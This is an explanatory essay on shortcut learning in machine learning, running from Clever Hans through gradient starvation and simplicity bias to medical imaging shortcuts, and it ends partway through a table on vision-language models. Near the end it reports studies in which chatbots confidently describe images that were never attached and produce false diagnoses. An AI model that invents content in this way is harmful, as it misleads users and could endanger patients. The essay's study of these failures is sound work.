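# Overreliance on AI as a "truth machine": how models follow prominent surface patterns instead of the intended signal

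## What it means for a model to follow the wrong signal

A "truth machine" is an AI system whose output people take as true, the way they take a thermometer's reading as the temperature. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) examined the idea soon after ChatGPT came out, and described AI systems in medicine, universities and hiring as becoming "de-facto arbiters of truth". The habit is also easy to find in ordinary arguments; in *Truth and AI*, Hargadon (2026) complains of people who paste a chatbot's answer into an online dispute as if that settled it. It may well spread. According to *Chatbots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks chatbots could become a default source of facts within a decade, though he doesn't consider this inevitable. His reason is that companies now connect chatbots to tools that search the web, retrieve documents and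 analyse data, which makes their answers more reliable.

In May 2026, Dan Klein, a UC Berkeley professor and co-founder of Scaled Cognition, said in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*: "These systems, they're not truth engines. They're plausibility engines." Klein's point is that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and finished tasks, each of which often goes along with truth but is not the same thing.

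A related problem arises even when developers train a model to give correct answers. The model can score well by responding to something that usually accompanies the right answer, and people may not notice until the two stop occurring together. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century who appeared to add, read, name musical notes and work out dates, and who tapped out the answers with a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission and believed the abilities were real. In September 1904, a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery.

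Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance. Pfungst showed Hans number cards that the questioner sometimes could not see. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he could not.

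The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When a questioner asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14, and 26 trials of this kind had much the same result. Earlier tests had shown that Hans needed the questioner, and these showed that he would follow the head movement even when it led to a wrong answer.

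Machine-learning researchers say a model shows a Clever Hans effect when it performs well by using features that correlate with the right labels in a dataset but have no bearing on the task. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), which defines the effect in roughly this way, cites a study in which Liu and colleagues classified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments of recorded interviews. The model probably relied on recording conditions, since those segments contain no speech that could reveal symptoms. Neural networks can also "predict" from a knee X-ray whether the patient drinks beer.

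### The basic terms

The *intended signal* is the property of the input that the answer should depend on, such as the number on the card, the disease in an X-ray or the truth of a claim. A *surface feature* is a property that is easy to detect but is not what the question is about, such as wording, length, format, source or, for Hans, the movement of the questioner's head. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a surface feature and the right answer that holds in some data but may not hold elsewhere. The head movement matched the answer only when the questioner knew it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "tap until the head goes up", that relies on a spurious correlation and works only while that correlation holds.

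The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had discussed under separate names, including the Clever Hans effect. Its simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location and ignored shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training pictures equally well, and nothing in the pictures marked shape as the property that people cared about.

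The problem persists in larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 spurious patterns on 15 models that take both images and text, and even the strongest models of the time frequently relied on these patterns. In *Chimera* (2025), however, larger models were somewhat less prone than smaller ones to answer questions about an image from the wording alone.

A *language model* is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then adjust it with human judgements. Munn and colleagues recount that for InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, 40 workers compared sample answers and marked the best. They also argue that such a model has no procedure for checking its output against the world. That is a fair description of the network by itself, but less so of a current chatbot that can look up documents.

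*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations for every word or piece of a word. *Salience* is how strongly a feature stands out in the activations compared with other features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives political leaning, sentiment and other people's beliefs as examples of features that can be more salient to a model than truth.

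A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to read off some property, such as "this statement is true". The method goes back to Alain and Bengio, who, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), first applied it to networks for image recognition. The version in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi's *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) is typical. The researchers take the activations at the full stop of a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France.", by which point the network has processed the whole of it, and subtract the average over all training sentences. The probe then computes

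p = σ(w · h)

where h is the resulting list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each of them, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until p is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones.

Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is reversed. Poulis and colleagues found such a reversal in some early layers, where a probe with a nearly perfect AUROC on plain sentences about cities ranked sentences containing "not" almost exactly backwards.

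### A worked example

Suppose a model has to sort 1,000 claims into true and false, and half are true. Most of the true claims sound official and most of the false ones sound casual, so judging by wording alone would give the right answer in 900 cases.

| | Official-sounding wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 450 | 50 |
| False claims | 50 | 450 |

A model that ignores the content and answers "true" whenever the wording sounds official gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right, an accuracy of 90%. Its AUROC is also 0.90 if ties count as half. But it gets all 100 claims wrong where the wording doesn't match the truth, which are the 50 true claims in casual language and the 50 false claims in official language.

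The model's accuracy is the rate at which wording and truth agree. On a set of documents where the two are unrelated, with 250 claims in each cell of the table, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. On a collection of well-drafted fraud letters, it could fall below 50%.

A second model assesses the content but errs at random on one claim in ten, so it also scores about 90%. However, it gets about 90 of the 100 awkward claims right, and it still scores about 90% on the new documents. No number of extra test claims from the original collection would separate the two models by overall score. The difference appears only on claims where the surface pattern and the truth disagree, or in data where the old link between them no longer holds.

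### Several meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning it arises by chance or from a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, so changing the tide would not brighten the sky. A model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might still do reasonably well, because the relationship is stable.

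Machine-learning researchers seldom use "spurious" so strictly. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them in depth, and found four other meanings. Some researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, others because it fails to generalise to new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does harm. The same correlation can be spurious in all four senses. When a network detected pneumonia partly from a metal token that hospital staff place in the corner of an X-ray, one could object that the token is irrelevant, that other hospitals place it differently, that no doctor would diagnose from it, or that patients could suffer. A correlation can also be spurious in one sense but not another. For example, a program that screens résumés exactly as human recruiters do would rely on correlations that people use, but it might do harm by reproducing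 the recruiters' prejudices.

Here a correlation is "spurious" if it fails to generalise, meaning that it holds in some data but need not hold elsewhere. One can test this by changing the data, without first settling how people reason or what causes what. But Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold in every conceivable dataset, every correlation would be spurious. The term therefore only makes sense relative to some range of uses. For example, official wording may be a decent guide within one well-kept archive, and a model that follows it would then serve someone who uses only that archive well, except in the cases where the wording misleads.

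### Accuracy, and whether anyone would notice

Researchers check whether a model's output is true by testing it against known answers, and they study people to find out whether users would notice if it were false. We can infer little about one from a good result on the other. A model that often makes absurd errors may do less damage than one that makes rare errors in flawless prose, because users will probably notice the absurd ones.

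*Overreliance*, which belongs to the second question, means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Rejecting correct output is the opposite fault, underreliance. Someone who accepts all 1,000 answers in the worked example is right 900 times and overrelies 100 times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that appropriate reliance requires people to tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones, so going along with an accurate system is not enough.

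That is hard to do from the answers alone. Someone who checks ten of the 1,000 claims at random has about a 35% chance of finding no errors, and finding one or two would not show what the errors have in common. A reader who judges by tone instead of checking is worse off. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users confuse stylistic polish with reliability. A user who does this judges claims much as the wording-only model does, and so agrees with it where it is wrong. Experiments on users also suggest this. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports one at Penn State in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot even when it was badly wrong.

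Expertise helps readers catch a model's errors, though sometimes only by luck. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarise a paper. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops that did not examine memory. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper himself.

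### Other causes of error

Wrong answers can have causes other than shortcuts, and one of these may explain the invented 27%. A model may lack the knowledge a question calls for, or the question may have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues treat such "impossible tasks" as a separate problem from salient features that compete with truth. The remedies also differ, because a model should report low confidence on an impossible task, whereas a model that follows the wrong feature may have all the information it needs. A model can also *overfit*, which in Geirhos and colleagues' classification means learning a rule that works on the training examples but fails even on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut does work on those new examples, so it is harder to catch. Wrong answers can also come from mistakes by the people who supplied the "correct" labels.

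A single wrong answer rarely shows whether a model lacked the relevant fact or followed a surface feature such as word frequency. Munn and colleagues cite a language model that tended to answer with common names such as "America" when the right answer was Namibia, a rarer word in its training text. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and still favoured the more frequent word. Because both explanations predict the same wrong answer, testing them would require varying the question, for instance by making the common name the correct answer or by supplying the missing fact.

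## Why training favours features that are easy to pick up

Shape and location predicted the labels of the star and moon pictures equally well, so the network's reliance on location came from the training process. This was partly chance, but training also fairly consistently favours features that a network can extract easily, sometimes even over features that predict the answer better.

### Many rules fit the same data

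D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts are enough to estimate only that difference. Infections grow at 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. But each patient initially infects an average of three others in the first case and 1.5 in the second, which leads to very different epidemics. In a simulation of this kind, parameters that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.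 The starting point of the computer's search determined which parameters it returned.

Models that score almost equally well on ordinary test data can perform very differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. All of them scored within a fraction of a point of 75.9% on ordinary test images, but their scores differed substantially on a different kind of image. The team also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different set of genetic variants to represent the same clusters of correlated variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British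 data would have helped very little in finding one that worked well for the other group.

Sometimes a shortcut adds information. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around a suspicious skin lesion after an examination that the photograph does not capture, so a model that ignores the ink would score worse on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification, in which identically trained models can differ from one another. If the shortcut improves the score, those models should all share the defect.

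### A calculation with two features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is enough to show why the difference matters.

Suppose every case has a label y, either +1 or −1. The intended feature x₁ always equals 0.2y, so it is perfectly predictive but small. The surface feature x₂ equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the other 10%. The model computes

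score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them to reduce the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)), a measure of error called the *loss*. Each case pushes a weight by y times the feature, multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. At the start that probability is ½ for every case. The average push on w₁ is therefore ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, and the push on w₂ is ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

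One step of size s gives the intended feature a weight of 0.1s and the surface feature a weight of 0.4s. The intended feature then contributes 0.2 × 0.1s = 0.02s to the size of the score, and the surface feature contributes 0.4s, or 20 times as much. The surface feature is five times as large, and its size affects both the weight update and the score, which gives a factor of 25. Its errors reduce that factor by only a fifth, to 20.

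After this step the model is right in 90% of cases and wrong in all the exceptions. With the intended feature alone, the same step would have made it right every time.

The table continues the calculation with steps of size 1.

| Steps | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of surface feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.65 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 90% |
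| About 250 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Reaches 100% |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Settles at 1.1 | 100% |

Progress is slow because the model soon becomes confident about the 90% of cases that the surface feature gets right, and those cases then push the weights very little. By step 100, the push on w₁ is less than a third of what it was at the start. Without the surface feature, the intended feature would have contributed about 1.3 by then instead of 0.7.

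### When longer training helps

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when some weighted combination of the features classifies every case correctly, such training brings the weights toward the direction of the *maximum-margin solution*. This is the smallest set of weights for which y times the score is at least 1 in every case. In the example, that requires 0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for the ordinary cases and 0.2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for the exceptions. Adding the two inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 5, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0, which uses only the intended feature.

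Training approaches that direction slowly, with the distance typically shrinking in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. In the example, the surface weight settles at about 1.1 and becomes unimportant only because the other weight keeps growing. A developer who stops training at step 100 therefore gets a model that follows the shortcut.

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, but this can make the shortcut permanent. If we add 0.005 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, the weights settle at about 3.2 and 1.6. The surface feature still contributes more than the intended one, and accuracy stays at 90% no matter how long training lasts.

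Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same set-up and proved that training approaches the intended feature more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. They also tested neural networks on images with an added surface feature. In one version of the data, equal numbers of images agreed and disagreed with the surface pattern. In the other, they duplicated the images that agreed until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Networks trained on the second version relied more on the surface feature, even though the copies contained no new information.

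Even unlimited training may not help on more realistic data. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on data with an intended feature that was always right, a shortcut ten times as large that was right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training cases correctly, but even after 50,000 passes through the training set it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. With so many noise columns, a model can use the shortcut for most cases and memorise the noise in the exceptions. This takes smaller weights than relying on the intended feature, so the maximum-margin solution favours the shortcut. Puli and colleagues propose losses that encourage the same margin on every case, and prove that in a version of this task, a model with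 exactly equal margins uses only the intended feature.

### Gradient starvation

The slowdown in the worked example is a simple form of *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) then gave conditions under which strengthening an already strong feature reduces a network's final response to a weaker one. The proof covers two classes and two interacting features in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training.

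They illustrate the problem with a book of chess positions in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows. Its errors are then close to zero, so further training does almost nothing to make it learn chess, although the positions contain the information it would need.

In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using colours that usually matched the labels in training and usually contradicted them in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test. But colour was also the more predictive feature in training. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time, while colour was right 80% or 90% of the time in the training sets. This result alone therefore does not show that networks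 prefer easy features to predictive ones. Better evidence comes from penalising the size of the network's outputs instead of its weights, which raised test accuracy to 68.4% with the same training data. That exact figure is optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to tune the settings for every method.

Celebrity photographs are a cleaner case because hair colour is visible in the picture. A network that sorted people into blond and dark-haired was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training set. With a version of the new penalty, accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell by three percentage points.

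### Simplicity bias

Simplicity, as well as size, can make a feature available. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by the number of straight pieces needed in the best rule based on it. A simple feature needs only one cut-off, while a complex one might have positive and negative cases alternating in five bands, so the rule has to change its answer four times.

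When both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple kind, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple feature. Shuffling the simple feature's values so that they no longer matched the labels reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the values of all the complex features had no effect.

Another test used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four kinds of image network learned the digits and ignored the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying the photographs alone.

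In another experiment, the simple feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature classified new data perfectly, but adding it to the training data lowered accuracy to about 95%. Shah and colleagues tried several standard remedies, including combining independently trained networks, but the combined models still did not use the complex features.

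LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a small neural network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither is informative by itself. A third input acts as a shortcut because it usually gives the label directly. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. In the limit, it gets every case right where the shortcut works and every exception wrong. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the matching rule without the shortcut. The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When their share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the matching rule while retaining the shortcut.

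The features that networks ignored in the digit and photograph task can still be learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found networks that used the photographs in the same task, with an approach that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features.

### Predictivity against availability

Shah and colleagues varied how complicated a feature was. Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's size and how well it predicted the label independently, and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The comparison matters because even the best classifier can rely partly on a surface feature when the intended feature predicts the label imperfectly.

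In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, the intended feature was right 90% of the time. Networks preferred the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available, and when it was available enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature. Linear models had little bias, which is consistent with the worked example because the example shows a linear model before it has settled on a solution. No rule could classify all of the artificial data correctly, so a linear model trained on it had a definite best solution to settle on.

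They also derived a rule for an approximation of a two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the average distance of each class from the dividing line, which increases with predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive one once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The rule predicts which feature the network favours, but not by how much. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so it could be very small.

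The researchers trained a network to classify birds in real photographs, varying how well the background predicted the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they removed patches or colour from the background, or enlarged the bird.

### More data, more variety and larger models

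More data can move a model away from a shortcut if the data include enough cases where the shortcut fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule's total cost is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's poor predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per label, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes nothing. The shortcut is cheaper up to 2,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper after that. If the shortcut never fails in training, D is zero for both rules and no amount of similar data will cause a switch. More varied data help by raising the cost of the shortcut.

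Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicted. The theory also implies that too much data can do harm, because with enough examples a model can learn complicated but unreliable cues, such as a large set of watermarks that identify where each image came from.

Whether a model learns shortcuts also depends on the kind of variety in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that robots learn shortcuts when each of the datasets pooled for training has little internal variety and the datasets differ greatly from one another. Adding another narrow dataset may therefore help little. A more targeted remedy is to add counterexamples. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), where models judge whether a statement follows from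 a set of rules, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019, though more complicated shortcuts could remain. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, training on artificial counterexamples helped models resist spurious patterns they had not seen before, but reduced their overall performance.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how far language models fall back on the general frequency of words, which is one possible reason for answering "America" when the right answer is Namibia. This reliance fell to about a quarter each time the number of activations per word doubled, and further training reduced it in 12 of 13 models. But *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up accidental patterns from the fine-tuning examples they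 shared, such as leaving out the usual introductory remark when a request contained "Write a Python function". The smallest model was affected most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

The two findings are compatible. Word frequency helps mainly when a model can extract little from the context, and larger models extract more. An accidental pattern in the fine-tuning data, however, remains predictive for a model of any size.

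Changes to training can matter more than model size. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared two sizes of T5, an older language model, on five text tests outside the training data. The smaller model averaged 69.9% and the larger 70.8%. The larger model reached 77.3% when the researchers blended its internal representations of typical training examples with those of exceptions that had the same label.

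None of this theory can identify which feature a given large model uses on a given task. The proofs start from a short list of known features, usually in a small or simplified network with random starting weights. A large language model has already learned from vast amounts of text before anyone trains it for a particular task, and nobody has a complete list of the features it could use or a measure of how available each one is. Even in the bird experiment, Hermann and colleagues had to test the trained network before they could conclude that the background was more available, because their evidence was that the network relied on it more than its predictivity could explain.

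## Image tests: predictions that do not depend on the relevant part of the image

Images make it easy to test which feature a trained network uses, because an experimenter can black out one organ, swap the image for another or leave it out, and then check whether the answers change. A simpler test is to keep the image unchanged and ask the network about something the image cannot show.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

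A *negative control* is a test on a question that the input cannot answer, so a good score reveals a shortcut. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays from a US osteoarthritis study. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. If knees carry no information about beer or beans, both figures should have been close to 0.5, the score for guessing.

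The networks relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers that varied between clinical sites, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. In a related study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the same collection to identify the clinical centre that had produced each X-ray, and it was right over 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed significantly between the centres.

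Even a moderate difference between centres would be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two centres of equal size supply the X-rays, and that 70% of patients drink beer at the first and 40% at the second. Then 64% of the drinkers come from the first centre, but only 33% of the abstainers do. A network that could identify only the centre would predict beer drinking with an AUROC of about 0.65.

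Hill and colleagues tried to remove such cues, with little success. When they took out differences in manufacturer or site, the networks picked up other patterns. The networks could also use details that people would not readily notice to predict the year an X-ray was taken. One would expect networks to switch patterns in this way if training favours whichever useful feature is easiest to extract, because removing that feature leaves the next easiest.

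The control assumes that the X-ray holds no real information about the answer, which is not quite certain here. A knee may indicate a patient's age, sex or build, each of which could correlate with drinking beer. *RoentMod* notes that networks can estimate such attributes accurately from medical images. A network that used them would still have no evidence of beer in the knee, but its predictions might stay more accurate at a new hospital than those of a network that used site markers.

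Hill and colleagues also point out that showing a network can learn a cue "merely establishes potential" and does not mean that the network uses the cue when trained for another task. Only testing a network that diagnoses arthritis from the same X-rays could show whether it uses the clinical centre.

*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites two well-known cases in radiology. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network's ability to detect pneumonia varied substantially between hospital systems, and in 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays could do so from confounding factors. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that the scanner's identity has predicted hip fractures, and that networks have used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Drains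 treat this condition, so a network that relies on them finds mainly patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

### Hiding the organ

*Masking* tests a network on a real diagnosis by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would examine. If accuracy survives, the network must be getting information from somewhere else. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues applied the method to 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

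The researchers made four masked versions of every X-ray. Two hid the lungs and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one version followed the outline of the lungs and the other used a rectangle, because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the shape of the lungs. They trained separate networks on the full images and on each masked version, then tested every network on every version.

Hiding the lungs reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. When the training and test images were masked the same way, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out. With that masking, the lowest AUROC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia.

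These networks could use only the rest of the picture. The networks trained on full images could also use the lungs, yet for all five conditions they did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, performance on three of the conditions was near chance or below it. Part of that drop may simply be due to unfamiliarity, since lungs on a black background look unlike anything in the training data. But unfamiliarity cannot explain why the same networks did well when the lungs were missing.

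Some legitimate evidence does survive the masking. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are gone, for example, and a little fluid may show at the edge of the mask. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the masked images. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them, one of which was an enlarged heart in a picture that still showed the heart. (The resident also found some full images hard to read without knowing whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back.)

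A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the condition. The networks scored higher than this on images without the lungs, so information about the patient does not explain their scores either.

Poor results on another hospital's images do not prove that a network used a shortcut on its original data, because a network can fail in a new hospital for many reasons. On 22,004 X-rays from a different collection, the networks trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned was specific to the original data. But the networks trained only on lungs did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67. The networks trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72 and did best on most conditions.

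A network can also use both the relevant organ and a shortcut. The researchers covered small patches of each image to estimate how much each patch contributed to the output. A pacemaker raised the network's score for an enlarged heart, but the heart itself also contributed.

In the same study, masking revealed no problem in one case, the detection of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On photographs of the back of the eye, the networks scored 0.68 with the full image, 0.78 with the disc alone, and 0.58 or 0.44 without the disc, depending on the mask. Networks that use the right part of the image should show roughly this pattern.

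But doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible region around the disc, but only in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC of the network trained on discs to a perfect 1.0. The network evidently treated a larger visible region as a sign of disease. The enlargement also revealed some of the surrounding tissue, though, so the test does not isolate the effect of the disc's size.

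Masking can thus show that a network needs a region, but not which property of that region it uses. Doctors may make the same error here, since they also tend to mistake large healthy discs for glaucoma. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relied on it would make more errors for some groups than for others.

### Taking the whole image away

A *vision-language model* accepts both images and text, as most current chatbots do. Researchers can test one by asking about an image without providing it. The correct response would be that the image is missing.

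Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without the images to models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing images over 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas licence plate. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

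The researchers then added a type of instruction common in tests of such models, telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data. This raised the rate of invented descriptions in all but one of the models set to reason at length. With added instructions like this, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. An instruction to use the visual evidence implies that there is some, and a note that the message had one attachment had a similar effect.

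This matters outside the laboratory because uploads sometimes fail. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, then asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were much more common. They included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. Models reported missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through APIs, but the note about an attachment largely removed this difference. The models date from 2025, so the rates may differ for later ones, although newer versions of a model did not always do better than older ones.

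Models can also answer many questions about images correctly without seeing the images. On six widely used tests of image understanding, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when researchers removed the images or video frames. The developers of one of these tests, MMMU-Pro, had already filtered out questions that models could answer from the text. GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the test's questions correctly without images, compared with 76% with them. Random guessing would give 25% on questions with four options.

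The percentage of accuracy that a model keeps without images can overstate the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On one of the medical tests, which consisted of yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random, and so keep 71% of its accuracy. It is better to compare the score without images to the score expected from guessing, and on MMMU-Pro that gap was still large.

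Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, made this comparison on 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Clinicians agreed that every question required the image. Each had five options, and the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
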